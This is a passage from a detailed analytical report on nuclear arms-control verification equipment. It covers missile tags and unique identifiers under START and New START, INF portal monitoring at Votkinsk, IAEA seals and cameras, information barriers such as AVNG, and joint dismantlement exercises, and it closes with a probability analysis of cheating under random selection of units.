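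These calculations hold only if the illegal weapons are somewhere inspectors may look. Tags cannot reveal missiles in a secret warehouse, but they make it risky to bring those missiles to declared bases and repair depots, so the host would need a separate, secret system for storing, maintaining and testing them. Fetter and Garwin also doubted that inspectors would ever find an untagged missile, because a host with one on its base would find an excuse to delay or refuse the inspection. The inspecting side would then have only the refusal as evidence, and other countries might have come to regard an untagged missile as the only acceptable proof.

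### Objections to tagging missiles

Most mobile missiles spend their service lives inside launch canisters, the tubes from which they are fired. A tag on the missile would be hard to read and might affect its flight, but a tag on the canister does not show which missile is inside. Fetter and Garwin considered sealing the canister, but thought this would probably complicate maintenance. They also considered wrapping it in a mesh made from one continuous optical fiber. The mesh would keep the missile and canister together but let technicians reach small components for adjustments and repairs.

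The host also had reason to worry about tracking. Satellites could easily count tags that broadcast their positions, but incoming warheads could home in on the same signals. Switching the tags off during a crisis might look like preparation for war. Even a tag that never transmits could, if it has its own number, let inspectors follow one missile's history and perhaps discover how often it was out of service.

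Fetter and Garwin suggested supplying twice as many tags as necessary and letting the host take a random half apart to check for hidden transmitters or explosives. But a host that takes tags apart also learns how to copy them, so Fetter and Garwin wanted to keep a few subtle features secret, such as an altered mix of isotopes in one part of the tag. The American designers allowed no hidden features, so their tags had to be impossible to copy even for someone who knew exactly how they worked.

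### The American tag program

According to *US START TID Development Program* (Fuller, 2006), the United States spent about $30 million over six years on tags for START. Fuller managed the work at the Department of Energy from 1990. The main candidate was the reflective particle tag, a patch of resin and shiny mineral grains. Sandia had begun developing it in the mid-1980s for use on the first stages of missiles.

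In 1988 or 1989, Livermore, another US nuclear weapons laboratory, quietly defeated the first version on behalf of the military's Joint Staff, so Tolk's assurance in 1992 that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a properly designed tag does not apply to every version. The government responded to the defeat by bringing in seven laboratories and usually having one try to defeat what another had built. The laboratories tried fiber-optic seals, electronic chips, tamper-indicating tape and plastic casts of surfaces, among other things. Many of the results are still secret.

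The two methods that passed were an improved particle tag and an ultrasonic reading of the random structure inside a missile's composite casing, which needed no added tag.

Hill, Dreasei and McCann (1994), in *Tagging RDT&E*, reported on the field testing by their company, BDM, for the Defense Nuclear Agency. In 1989 the United States demonstrated the particle tag to the Soviet START delegation, although it was not yet ready for production. BDM then made ten sets of reading equipment fit for field use and ran operational tests in November 1990 and April 1992. The improved tag was easier to apply and hardened faster. BDM also tested an acoustic method from Los Alamos, which identifies an object by the frequencies at which it vibrates, on stages of American Minuteman missiles and on complete missiles. The acoustic readings were not yet repeatable enough.

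The two accounts disagree about the ultrasonic method. Fuller lists it as ready for deployment. According to Hill and colleagues, it rejected genuine samples too often, especially if the scanner was slightly out of position, and its developers recommended shelving it. Their report is probably more reliable on this point, since BDM did the tests and wrote them up soon afterwards. The particle tag was therefore the only one of the two close to field use.

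Sandia also had the idea of a "Buddy Tag", which the host keeps near a missile instead of attaching it (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017, *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*). The host receives one tag per permitted missile and, at a short-notice inspection, has to produce one for every missile on the site. If a base has ten missiles and only nine tags, the host might try to bring in a tenth from elsewhere, but a motion sensor in the tag would record the journey.

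This removes most of the safety objections and the need to attach a tag that nobody can move. But it works only if no missile can leave the base between the announcement and the inspection, so someone has to watch the perimeter. DeLand and colleagues built a modern prototype to explore limits on warheads, which are much easier to smuggle out than missiles.

### What START required

START, which the two countries signed on 31 July 1991, used none of these devices. Its rules are in an annex, the U.S. State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, which defines a unique identifier as a production number that never repeats. The host applied it with its own technology. The rules covered only intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) for mobile launchers:

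- **Missiles that existed when the treaty was signed.** If the missile was kept in a canister, the number went on the canister.
- **Missiles that left the factory later.** Both the canister and the missile's first stage had numbers, and the host had to report which stage belonged with which canister. It could not change the numbers.
- **Missiles without canisters.** The number went on the first stage.

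Inspectors could read the numbers during most types of inspection and at monitored factory gates. The host's escort chose where they stood, but the spot had to allow an accurate reading. If a number was out of sight, the host had to repeat it on a visible part of the surface. If a first stage was inside a canister, inspectors could read its number only if it was visible without opening the canister, or if the host took the missile out to destroy it.

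The narrow scope probably reflects what the treaty limited. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), a summary of a study for Congress, shows that by July 1990 both sides planned to limit the number of stored missiles only for ICBM types they had tested from mobile launchers.

### Why numbers prevailed

Nobody has published a definitive explanation of why the negotiators chose numbers. Fuller, who took part in the American selection process, thought it plausible that one or both governments found the high-technology tags too complicated or intrusive, or that the choice was made for political convenience. Fetter and Garwin had warned that tags would make a treaty longer and harder to negotiate, and advised using them only if agreement was impossible without them.

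Using painted numbers also removed the host's main objections. Neither side had to certify a foreign device or let the other attach anything to its missiles, and a painted number cannot transmit signals. The second operational test of the particle tag took place in April 1992, nine months after the treaty was signed.

The numbers provided weaker proof because START gave inspectors the right to read them but not to test whether they were genuine. If a host built an extra missile and gave its canister the number 1197, the copy would look as valid as the original. Inspectors could discover the duplication by seeing both missiles, or by finding number 1197 at one base when the host's reports placed it at another. The host would also have to explain any number that inspectors found but its reports did not list. A cheating host therefore has to keep its reports consistent with its missiles, which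 becomes harder with each inspection, but the numbers do not prove that a missile is the only one with its number.

Pairing the numbers on canisters and first stages made it riskier to swap missiles between canisters. But an inspector might have to wait until a missile's destruction to see both numbers.

### Watching the factory gates

Counting missiles as they leave the factory makes duplicate numbers harder to exploit. Under START, the host had to tell the monitors each new mobile missile's number before the missile passed through the factory gate. To add a missile with a copied number, the host would have to build it somewhere else or smuggle it out.

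Gate monitoring began under the INF Treaty, which banned both countries' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. From July 1988, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories, day and night, for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city, and the Soviets to Magna in Utah. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter but not enter the factory.

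Votkinsk was harder to monitor. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the factory had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars. The canister hid the clearest difference, the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 meters in the SS-20 and 3.07 meters in the SS-25.

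American inspectors could require eight canisters a year to be opened, at times they chose. These openings helped deter cheating, but the sample was small. If the factory had shipped 80 missiles in a year and four had been disguised SS-20s, eight random openings would have had only about a 35 per cent chance of finding at least one. The Americans therefore wanted to X-ray every railcar that might contain a banned missile.

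The Americans' other equipment at Votkinsk was fairly ordinary and included traffic lights, gates, closed-circuit television and infrared sensors that measured the outline of passing vehicles. The treaty also allowed scales, but they decided not to install them. At Magna, where 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week, the Soviets chose not to install an X-ray system. They checked large cargo with a measuring tape and a fixed rod.

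### The CargoScan dispute

The American X-ray system, CargoScan, measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage as a cable pulled the railcar through a building. The treaty authorized the system, but the Soviets had to approve its technical documents, equipment and operating procedures. The Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990, tested it and declared the system ready.

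The Soviets did not agree. In late February they raised concerns about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of data on magnetic tape. The American commander answered each point and argued that the treaty and a recent agreement on procedures already gave the United States the right to use the machine.

On 1 March a railcar with a missile left the factory. The Soviets refused to let the Americans scan it, and both sides agreed to keep it in a building in the American compound while their governments discussed the matter. On 9 March the Soviets announced they were moving it out. The Americans photographed the missile, had its canister opened and looked inside. Two more railcars left the same day after manual inspection but without a scan.

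The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both governments then spent five days at Votkinsk on the machine and its procedures, and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without making CargoScan less effective. The machine was in use by the end of March. Lifflander (2015), in *The Moscow Times*, called the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty and a disagreement over whether the machine was ready.

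The dispute shows that certifying a device can require more than proving it works, even after a treaty has authorized it. The Americans had established that CargoScan worked, but the Soviets wanted to know whether it was safe beside a fueled missile and what information would leave on the tapes. Settling the procedures before installation might have prevented the crisis. The right to open canisters made the crisis less serious, because it gave the Americans some evidence about the first missile while CargoScan was not in use.

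INF gate monitoring ended on 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's history, *Making the World Safer*. START also had gate monitoring, at two former Soviet sites and one American site. For ordinary inspections, START inspectors relied on much simpler tools. The list in the US State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* begins with five 30-meter and ten 3-meter measuring tapes for each American team.

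### New START and its end

New START extended identifiers to many more weapons but dropped permanent monitoring at the gates. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities*, each country had to put an unchangeable identifier on every ICBM, submarine-launched ballistic missile and heavy bomber, old or new. The host country again used its own technology and could choose the identifier's size. Each missile had to carry the identifier on its first stage, with a copy on its canister or other container. Deployed missiles also needed a copy on or beside the launcher.

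The type of inspection determined which identification numbers inspectors could read, and the escort decided where the inspectors stood. At bases with deployed weapons, they could read the identification numbers of a missile they had chosen for a warhead count, the bombers they had chosen, and all undeployed missiles on the site. At other sites, they could read those of undeployed missiles, bombers and destroyed solid-fuel missiles, but not those of missiles in test launchers.

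Inspectors could read the copy of the missile's number beside the launcher without opening a silo. But the copy was weaker evidence than a number on the missile itself, because it showed only which missile the host said was inside.

The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, a critical assessment, objected to the loss of continuous monitoring at mobile-missile factories. The objection has some merit for identifiers, because monitors at the gate gave the inspecting side its own count of new missiles to compare with the host's list. Without them, it relied more on satellites, occasional inspections and the host's notifications to discover an extra missile with a copied number.

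New START and its identifier rules expired on 5 February 2026. START had ended in 2009 and the INF Treaty in 2019, so no earlier treaty's rules apply. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for another year, but such a promise does not require either side to report identifiers or show them to inspectors. The identifiers are probably still on the missiles, since manufacturers need production numbers for their own records. Each side also has the other's old lists, but these become less useful as the two countries build, move and scrap missiles without reporting it. A new treaty could adopt the same numbering system quickly, but inspectors would first have to establish which missiles now exist.

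## Who designs, buys, owns and approves the equipment

American and Soviet negotiators avoided many arguments over foreign equipment by having each host number its own missiles. The IAEA cannot rely on the host to supply cameras and electronic seals, because their main purpose is to record what the host does when no inspector is there. Instead, it depends heavily on a small group of other governments and firms.

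### From need to approval

The Field Verifiable Passive Seal, the replacement for the metal cap, went through most of the usual stages, starting with inspectors' need to check seals on site instead of sending them to Vienna. The IAEA now ranks such needs formally. For its January 2026 list of priorities, it consulted every division of its safeguards department. Section heads and directors then ranked each need by how much meeting it would improve verification, how much work that would save, whether the benefit justified the cost, how serious it would be to go without, and how urgent the need was.

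The list describes the results the IAEA wants, not how to achieve them. One top priority is to track casks in transit without an inspector present. A separate plan, which the agency revises every two years, turns the priorities into specific tasks. *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* (2022), one of these plans, runs to 210 pages. The agency's 2020 requirements for a new passive seal were unusually specific.

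In the late 1990s the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that the IAEA had no research and development resources of its own. The agency relied mainly on Member State Support Programmes, through which governments provide money, equipment, experts and laboratory work. According to Sonnier, for example, the IAEA asked the US support program in late 1985 for a study on sealing spent-fuel shipping casks, which the program approved and assigned to Sandia. Sandia's staff talked to people who knew the casks used in their countries and to two American manufacturers. They concluded that inspectors could effectively seal many existing casks at the bolts or nuts that hold them closed.

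The IAEA's own engineers, however, led the design of the new passive seal. The agency can evidently do some development itself, at least for a small device without electronics.

The next stage is a vulnerability assessment by an independent body, which the IAEA requires for every sealing system. Assessors who don't see a design until it is finished can often do little more than list its faults. In *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems*, Brockman, Johnston and colleagues (2010) therefore recommended involving assessors early and often during development. The IAEA's VOID-3 adhesive seal was developed this way. Brockman and colleagues acknowledge that this approach costs more and delays deployment.

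Early involvement may also make assessors less independent. Someone who helped choose a seal's adhesive may be slower to suspect it later. An inspectorate can deal with this by having a second team attack the finished seal, but few people have the necessary skills. Two of Brockman's co-authors, Kravtchenko and Wishard, were also among the IAEA staff who worked on the new passive seal.

Engineers also test whether the device can withstand heat, radiation and rough handling. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* reports that the IAEA tested prototypes of the new seal in field conditions and extreme situations before adopting it. According to the agency's 2011 handbook, the IAEA also checks whether equipment meets its specifications, works reliably, and is suitable for transport and for use by inspectors in a nuclear plant. A quality assurance procedure covering both hardware and software then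 leads to authorization for routine use.

The IAEA can limit an authorization to particular facilities, as it did for its deep-learning image review. The process can also depend on several countries. The Robotized Cherenkov Viewing Device is a partly autonomous machine that checks spent fuel under water by the faint glow around it. The Swedish and Finnish programs supported tests at nuclear facilities and the Australian program developed software for it, but the agency itself authorized the device.

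After authorization, the IAEA has to buy, track and eventually replace the equipment. In June 2025 its safeguards asset registry had about 55,600 active items, from computers to laboratory instruments. They had cost more than €259 million, an average of about €4,700 each. The agency expects replacement costs from the late 2020s to exceed the funding it has historically received for them. If the extra money does not arrive, the agency will have to keep old designs in service longer.

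### Dependence on a few suppliers

In the year to June 2025, 23 states and the European Commission supported the IAEA through 281 tasks in 28 technical areas. The United States, Russia and China all have support programs, despite their rivalry. But the agency was using its equipment in 59 states, and the 36 or more that had no support program have to accept equipment that other governments helped to develop.

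There are also few commercial suppliers. Canberra, an instrument maker now part of the American company Mirion, supplied the EOSS electronic seal and the DCM-C5 camera. In the 1990s it also supplied one of the IAEA's two new portable radiation analyzers. The agency's annual safeguards report and list of priorities do not break purchases down by supplier, so Canberra's share is unclear.

Dependence on one supplier creates risks. The firm may go out of business or stop making a part. A hidden flaw in one camera model may affect hundreds of sites at once. A government might also press a firm under its jurisdiction to add a secret function, and a host cannot easily rule this out.

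Even so, using few suppliers has advantages. In the late 1990s the IAEA was field-testing three digital camera systems, one each from France, Germany and the United States. Keeping all three would have meant three sets of spare parts, training courses and vulnerability assessments. The agency instead based its surveillance systems on a single module. It is probably better for experts to test one design thoroughly for weaknesses than to test three briefly. The market is also small. If the IAEA replaced its nearly 1,400 cameras every 20 years, it would buy about 70 a year, hardly enough to keep several specialist manufacturers in business.

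The agency could reduce the risk without paying for rival products. It could hold the full design documents, so that another firm could take over production, and choose assessors from outside the manufacturer's country.

The IAEA also depends on donors, because its regular budget pays for inspections but improvements rely heavily on voluntary contributions. The January 2026 list labels each need by subject so that donors can find the areas that interest them. This makes it easier to raise money, but a need that interests no donor may wait for years. The IAEA wants more predictable funding and is considering a fund, or something similar, for contributions from private companies. Such a fund would need strict rules, because a company might donate money to develop a type of seal that it later hoped to sell to the agency.

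### Sharing equipment

Joint-use equipment saves money and space because a storage hall does not need separate cameras for the IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's inspectorate. The two organizations agreed in 1992 to share equipment and inspection work while each drew its own conclusions. National and regional authorities also supply cameras, help maintain joint-use systems and write software for reviewing the data.

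When the IAEA and Euratom share a camera, they have to decide who holds its cryptographic keys. Public-key signatures solve this for authentication, because both inspectorates can check a picture without being able to forge one. Encryption needs separate arrangements, because each inspectorate has to be able to decrypt the pictures.

Servicing is harder to share. A national authority that owns a camera may send a technician to replace a faulty circuit board. If the technician can also install new software or a new key, the IAEA can no longer be sure that later pictures are genuine. The IAEA could place its own seal on the camera's protected core, let the owner replace only outer parts such as the power supply, and attend any repair that opens the core. This would delay some repairs, especially at remote sites.

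Who receives the data first also matters. If the pictures go through the national authority, it may see a suspicious movement hours before the IAEA does. It can't alter a signed picture undetected, but it can delay the picture and prepare an explanation. Sending the data to both parties at the same time removes this advantage. The IAEA now collects data directly from cameras and radiation sensors as far as possible, which leaves fewer intermediate computers that someone else might control.

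Two inspectorates that use the same software may make the same mistakes. Euratom developed iRAP, a program for reviewing surveillance and radiation data. Finch, Chernikova and colleagues report in *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal* that the IAEA adopted iRAP and agreed to develop it jointly with Euratom. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA authorized it for more than 20 additional facilities. If iRAP overlooked a cask leaving a store, both inspectorates might conclude that nothing had moved. Each could guard against this by checking some of the original signed data with a different program.

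### Seals that operators attach and remove

Plans for burying spent fuel extend the sharing of work. In Sweden, casks will travel about once a day, for several decades, from a plant that packs the fuel into canisters to an underground repository. Someone has to seal each cask before it leaves, then check and remove the seal when it arrives.

*Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), a Sandia study that examined the Swedish plans, found that the IAEA allowed operators to attach seals or remove them, but not both, so inspectors would have to be continuously present at one or more sites. The study proposed designing a seal that an operator could attach, check and remove with the IAEA's approval. Finch and colleagues expected that operators would almost certainly have to both attach and remove seals.

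Under the existing rule, an inspector handles the seal at one end of the journey. If the operator attaches it, an inspector can examine it before anyone takes it off. If an inspector attaches it, the operator can remove it and keep it for the inspector. If the operator both attaches and removes the seal, all the evidence comes from the equipment.

A camera alone is not enough at the repository. An operator could show the camera a dummy cask while a colleague, out of view, removed the genuine seal from the real one. Someone could then slip the seal into view beside the dummy. The camera would record what looked like a normal unsealing, and the seal would log an opening at the right time, but the fuel would be in the real cask.

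One remedy is to connect an electronic seal to the camera just before the operator opens it, so that the seal's identity and log appear with the picture. Nuclear Engineering International described such a system in the 1990s, with software that guided the operator through the steps. The connection must work only for a seal in the camera's view, or the operator could connect the genuine seal from outside the picture. The unsealed cask also has to stay under surveillance until an inspector checks it. That may be possible at an ordinary storage site, but the operator of a repository on a daily schedule may bury the canister before the inspector can check it.

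A small failure rate would then matter a great deal. If each of Sweden's roughly 6,000 canisters traveled in its own cask and the seal or camera failed on one per cent of journeys, inspectors would have doubts about 60 canisters, and digging them up to remeasure the fuel would be impractical.

Finch and colleagues suggest that each cask may need two independent seals. They say cameras on ships or trucks, radiation detectors and location tracking could also be added, although tracking may raise security concerns. *Developing Design Criteria for Safeguards Seals for Spent Fuel Transportation Casks*, a related Sandia study, recommends building seals into the casks because seals attached to the outside of current designs might not give enough assurance. Built-in seals would give the operator fewer chances to attach a seal wrongly, but the IAEA would also have to trust the cask's manufacturer.

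### The spying case in Iraq

Hosts have good reason to worry that monitoring equipment may do more than its declared job. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The commission also monitored sites that could produce such weapons, partly with remote cameras. It depended on governments to lend it staff, equipment and intelligence.

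In January 1999, weeks after the inspectors had left Iraq, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's work to gather intelligence for itself. Barton Gellman published the most detailed account of the monitoring equipment in the *Washington Post* that March. According to Gellman, some of the technicians who built the relay stations for the camera signals were American intelligence operatives. He wrote that, without the commission's knowledge, they hid antennas in the stations that could intercept the Iraqi military's microwave communications.

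The commission accepted intelligence help from governments, including help intercepting Iraqi communications to find hidden weapons. US officials acknowledged assisting it but said the purpose was disarmament. The account of the hidden antennas relies on unnamed US government employees and classified documents, so outsiders cannot check every detail. Iraq's broader charge, that the inspectors as a whole were American spies, goes well beyond this evidence. Richard Butler, the commission's chairman, denied that the commission had spied for any country.

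If Gellman's account is correct, the cameras could have worked as agreed while the stations relaying their pictures served another purpose. Examining only the cameras would not have revealed this. Certification therefore has to cover masts, power supplies and cables, as well as the people who install them.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. The IAEA still accepts "cost-free experts" paid by member states. They provide skills the agency might not otherwise be able to afford, but a host country may reasonably ask which government is paying the person who installs a camera.

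### Iran's accusations

Iranian officials accused the IAEA in 2025 of bias and of letting confidential information reach Israel, which attacked Iran's nuclear sites that June. This accusation came from the state under inspection, whereas much of the evidence about UNSCOM in Iraq came from officials of the government that had allegedly done the spying.

The agency protects against leaks in general through a confidentiality regime that its governing board approved in 1997. Staff can access information only if they need it for their work, and the most sensitive data are on a network isolated from the internet. These measures make leaks less likely, but the agency cannot use them to prove to a suspicious state that none has occurred.

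Joint examination of the equipment might settle a specific claim about a camera or seal, but not one about leaked documents. This became harder in February 2026, when the IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran, as it reported to its board that June (IAEA, 2026).

### Who should own the equipment

An inspectorate and a host have four main ways to obtain equipment, and each is best in some circumstances.

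| Source | Best case for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The inspectorate owns it | The inspectorate controls it from purchase to disposal and can use the same design everywhere | The host must accept hardware that it did not build |
| The host builds it | The host already knows that it is safe and reveals no secrets | The host can hide a switch or a false signal in it |
| Both sides build it | Both can understand every component | Development is slow and requires experts on both sides |
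| A third party builds it | Neither side controls the design | Both must trust the third party and its government |

For civilian nuclear material, the best starting point is usually for the inspectorate to own the equipment. The IAEA deals with many hosts and could not develop a separate camera with each one. Its cameras mostly record commercially sensitive information rather than weapons secrets, so encrypting the data and limiting the field of view may satisfy the host.

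Host-built equipment is reasonable when inspectors can check it directly, as with a painted missile number or a lamp in a storage hall. It is much riskier when the equipment is a sealed box that calculates a result. If the box contains nuclear secrets, the host may have to build it anyway, and the inspector then needs a way to take copies apart.

Joint development is most useful for this kind of equipment, especially when only two countries are involved and both have weapons laboratories. Both sides still have to guard the finished instrument.

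Buying ordinary commercial products is one way to use a third party without choosing a neutral government. If the inspector and host pick a standard sensor at random from a large stock, the manufacturer cannot know which unit will go to a treaty site. Random choice does not help if every unit has the same flaw, and ordinary products rarely have the tamper protection inspectors need. The two sides would still have to agree on an enclosure, and on who could be alone with the sensor before they closed the enclosure.

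## Joint exercises on equipment that both sides must trust

A nuclear warhead is probably the hardest object to verify with shared equipment. According to the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), negotiators traditionally counted missiles and bombers instead of verifying warheads directly, because warheads are small, secret and easy to hide. To verify dismantlement, inspectors would have to establish that a closed container holds a real warhead, or the plutonium part of one. Otherwise the host could dismantle a dummy and keep the weapon.

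A good radiation detector could identify the plutonium, but its readings would also reveal details of the weapon's design. The host wants to keep those details from a rival, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars it from helping other countries build such weapons. An information barrier hides the readings, but the inspector must then trust a result without seeing the data behind it.

Inspectors normally test a doubtful instrument on a sample whose contents they have checked independently. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001) explain in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* that this is difficult for weapon parts because the most suitable samples would come from the secret stock, and checking them would reveal secret information. Inspectors must instead use unclassified plutonium, which may be quite unlike the real items.

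### How an information barrier works

Langner and colleagues describe a system, known as AVNG, that experts from the United States, Russia and the IAEA specified together. It answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the container holds plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as in weapons-grade material, and whether the mass of plutonium exceeds an agreed threshold. A measurement works as follows:

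1. At start-up, the operators calibrate the gamma-ray detector, measure the background radiation and check the neutron counter with a californium source.
2. They put the closed container into a shielded enclosure. The system is in secure mode by default, and in this mode nobody can attach a monitor or printer.
3. An operator starts the measurement with a simple switch, the only kind of control.
4. Both detectors collect data at the same time, so that secret readings stay in memory as briefly as possible.
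5. Small computers analyze the readings. Their software is on chips that nobody can rewrite, and the readings are in memory that loses its contents without power.
6. Another unit compares the results with the thresholds and reduces each one to yes or no.
7. A one-way connection passes the answers to a display outside the barrier.

A separate circuit, the security watchdog, cuts the power if anyone intrudes while the system is in secure mode, which erases the readings.

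The system needs both detectors to determine the mass. Roughly speaking, the neutrons indicate how much plutonium-240 there is, and the gamma rays give its ratio to plutonium-239. If the item contains 30 grams of plutonium-240 and the ratio is 0.06, it also contains 500 grams of plutonium-239, for a total of 530 grams. With a threshold of 500 grams, the inspector would learn only that the item passes.

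In open mode, inspectors can see all the data from unclassified samples. The security circuits connect to the measuring equipment only through the power supply, so the equipment receives no signal about which mode is on. This rules out the simplest kind of hidden switch, but a hidden program might still recognize a weapon part from the radiation readings.

The secrecy also made repairs harder. Two American prototypes had intermittent faults that occurred only in secure mode, when no diagnostic information was available, and the builders spent a long time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested a display that would show error codes only to the host, but the inspector would need assurance that the host could not use the extra connection to tamper with the system.

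### The Trilateral Initiative

In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA explored how the agency could monitor plutonium from weapons programs without learning secrets. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) traces the equipment that resulted. The United States demonstrated the first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999, but nobody had certified it for use on secret items or authenticated it.

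In August 2000 they showed a Russian delegation a second system, in a demonstration that was not part of the initiative but involved many of the same experts. The system measured unclassified plutonium and a component of an American nuclear weapon, checking six attributes in about an hour, including the plutonium's age and whether the object was symmetrical. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* records that the Russians chose a plutonium oxide sample for a repeat measurement, saw the watchdog shut the system down, and then examined the equipment up close.

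The demonstration gave the host more reason to trust the system than it gave the inspector. American officials had certified the system and were willing to use it to measure a real weapon component in front of Russian visitors. They had documented it as if Russia were going to authenticate it, but a visit of a few days could not give the Russians as much assurance as taking the system apart.

The initiative ended after political priorities changed in Washington and Moscow, but work on AVNG continued under a separate US–Russian agreement. The Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov built the system with American money and demonstrated it in June 2009, more than 11 years after the experts had begun meeting. According to Smith and MacArthur (2019), the Russians put the detectors in what was essentially a shielded room instead of the boxes the Americans had used, and they relied more on software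 to control access to information.

AVNG was certified for the Russian site. The Americans' confidence in it rested mainly on joint measurements of plutonium standards. *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010) calls this less than ideal. A program that gave correct results for standards and false ones for weapon parts would pass this test.

Luke concluded that adversaries can design an instrument together, but that it takes a great deal of work. The experts held monthly calls and at first met twice a year, yet Luke thought they should have communicated more. Staff turnover, budgets and policy decisions outside the experts' control caused delays. Their task was unusually well defined because they had agreed on the three attributes and on the need for a barrier. Negotiators of a new treaty might have to settle both first.

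### The UK–Norway exercise

In 2007, Britain and Norway began the first attempt by a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them to collaborate on verifying disarmament. *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010), the two governments' report, describes their main exercise, held in Norway in June 2009. VERTIC, a non-governmental organization, observed the exercise.

The countries swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb, and Britain played "Luvania", the non-nuclear state sending the inspectors. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt-60, so nobody could learn real weapon secrets. Dismantlement took several days, and at agreed points the hosts presented the cobalt to the inspectors in a new sealed container.

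Each country had built a copy of a jointly designed information barrier. The barrier analyzed gamma rays, showed a green light if the declared material was present and a red one if it was not, and then deleted the data. Both copies worked in the exercise.

For safety and security reasons, the host supplied all the equipment used in the dismantlement area, and its staff attached the seals while the inspectors watched. To make the commercial seals unique, the inspectors mixed glitter they had brought with adhesive and applied it to the seals in their own office shortly before use. They later checked the glitter's random pattern in photographs. They had seals on the containers and inside the rooms, which they had first swept with radiation monitors to check for other radioactive material. The sweeps took a long time.

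With glitter seals, the host could control the hardware near the bomb while the inspectors controlled the pattern that identified each seal. The host could not prepare a duplicate seal in advance because it did not know the pattern. However, it also supplied the photographic equipment, and a doctored camera might have shown the original pattern on a replacement seal. The teams did not authenticate host-supplied equipment during the exercise.

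The UK-Norway Initiative's *Presentation on the UK Norway Initiative on nuclear warhead dismantlement verification* concludes that inspectors need both measurements and seals to keep track of the material. The exercise is good evidence that seals are necessary and that the procedure was workable, but not that the glitter seals would have withstood an attack.

### LETTERPRESS

In 2015 the United States and Sweden joined Britain and Norway in the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. Its first field exercise, LETTERPRESS, took place in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former British nuclear weapons store. It followed two years of meetings, according to the partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018).

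The exercise covered the period between removing warheads from deployment and delivering them for dismantlement. The inspectors followed simulated warheads through storage and transport and tried to confirm that the host had declared everything on the site. They also dealt with warheads that were to stay in service, which made the task harder than following one bomb because the host could try to swap warheads between the two groups.

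In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) associate LETTERPRESS with electrical and mechanical seals and reflective particle tags. Although they call these methods simple but robust, they do not report how many seals inspectors misread or how many openings they missed. The partnership's statement, from six months after the exercise, describes aims and activities but gives no seal results, so neither source shows how well the seals resisted tampering.

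France and Germany held an exercise at Jülich in April 2022 for the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), using more advanced technology than in their first, in 2019. The Norwegian radiation safety authority, DSA (2024), reported a Quad exercise with about 40 participants at Sandia. The exercise added continuous monitoring to show that a site was not secretly making or maintaining weapons.

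These exercises rarely include anyone who is really cheating. *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (2019) describes LETTERPRESS as role-playing. Organizers could secretly offer a few players a reward for swapping an item and see whether the inspectors notice. But one detection in one attempt would be consistent with a detection rate as low as five per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Organizers would need many repetitions for a more precise estimate, which is practical in bench tests of seals but hardly in a week-long exercise.

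### Random selection

Random selection, which MacArthur and colleagues proposed for jointly designed instruments, can also help when one side supplies all the copies. Suppose the inspector supplies ten supposedly identical units. The host picks one at random for the measurement and five others to dismantle and check for hidden transmitters or memory. The inspector cheats successfully if the unit in use is altered and the host finds nothing wrong with the five dismantled units.

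With one altered unit, the chance of success is 1/10, or 10 per cent. With two, the chance that one of them goes into use is 2/10, and the other must then be among the four of the remaining nine that nobody opens:

2/10 × 4/9 ≈ 9 per cent.

With three altered units, two have to escape:

3/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 = 5 per cent.

These figures assume that dismantling always reveals an alteration. The table shows the results if dismantling reveals only some alterations, assuming each altered unit has the same independent chance of discovery.

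| Altered units out of ten | Examination always finds an alteration | Finds 90% | Finds 50% | Finds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 10% | 14% | 19% |
| 3 | 5% | 7% | 15% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 12% | 40% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.001% | 3% | 59% |

A cheater does best by altering one or two units if the examiners are careful, and all ten if they are poor. The real risk may be higher than the table shows, because examiners who overlook an alteration in one unit will probably overlook the same alteration in the next. If their microscope cannot resolve a change inside a chip, a cheater can make that change in every unit and succeed every time.

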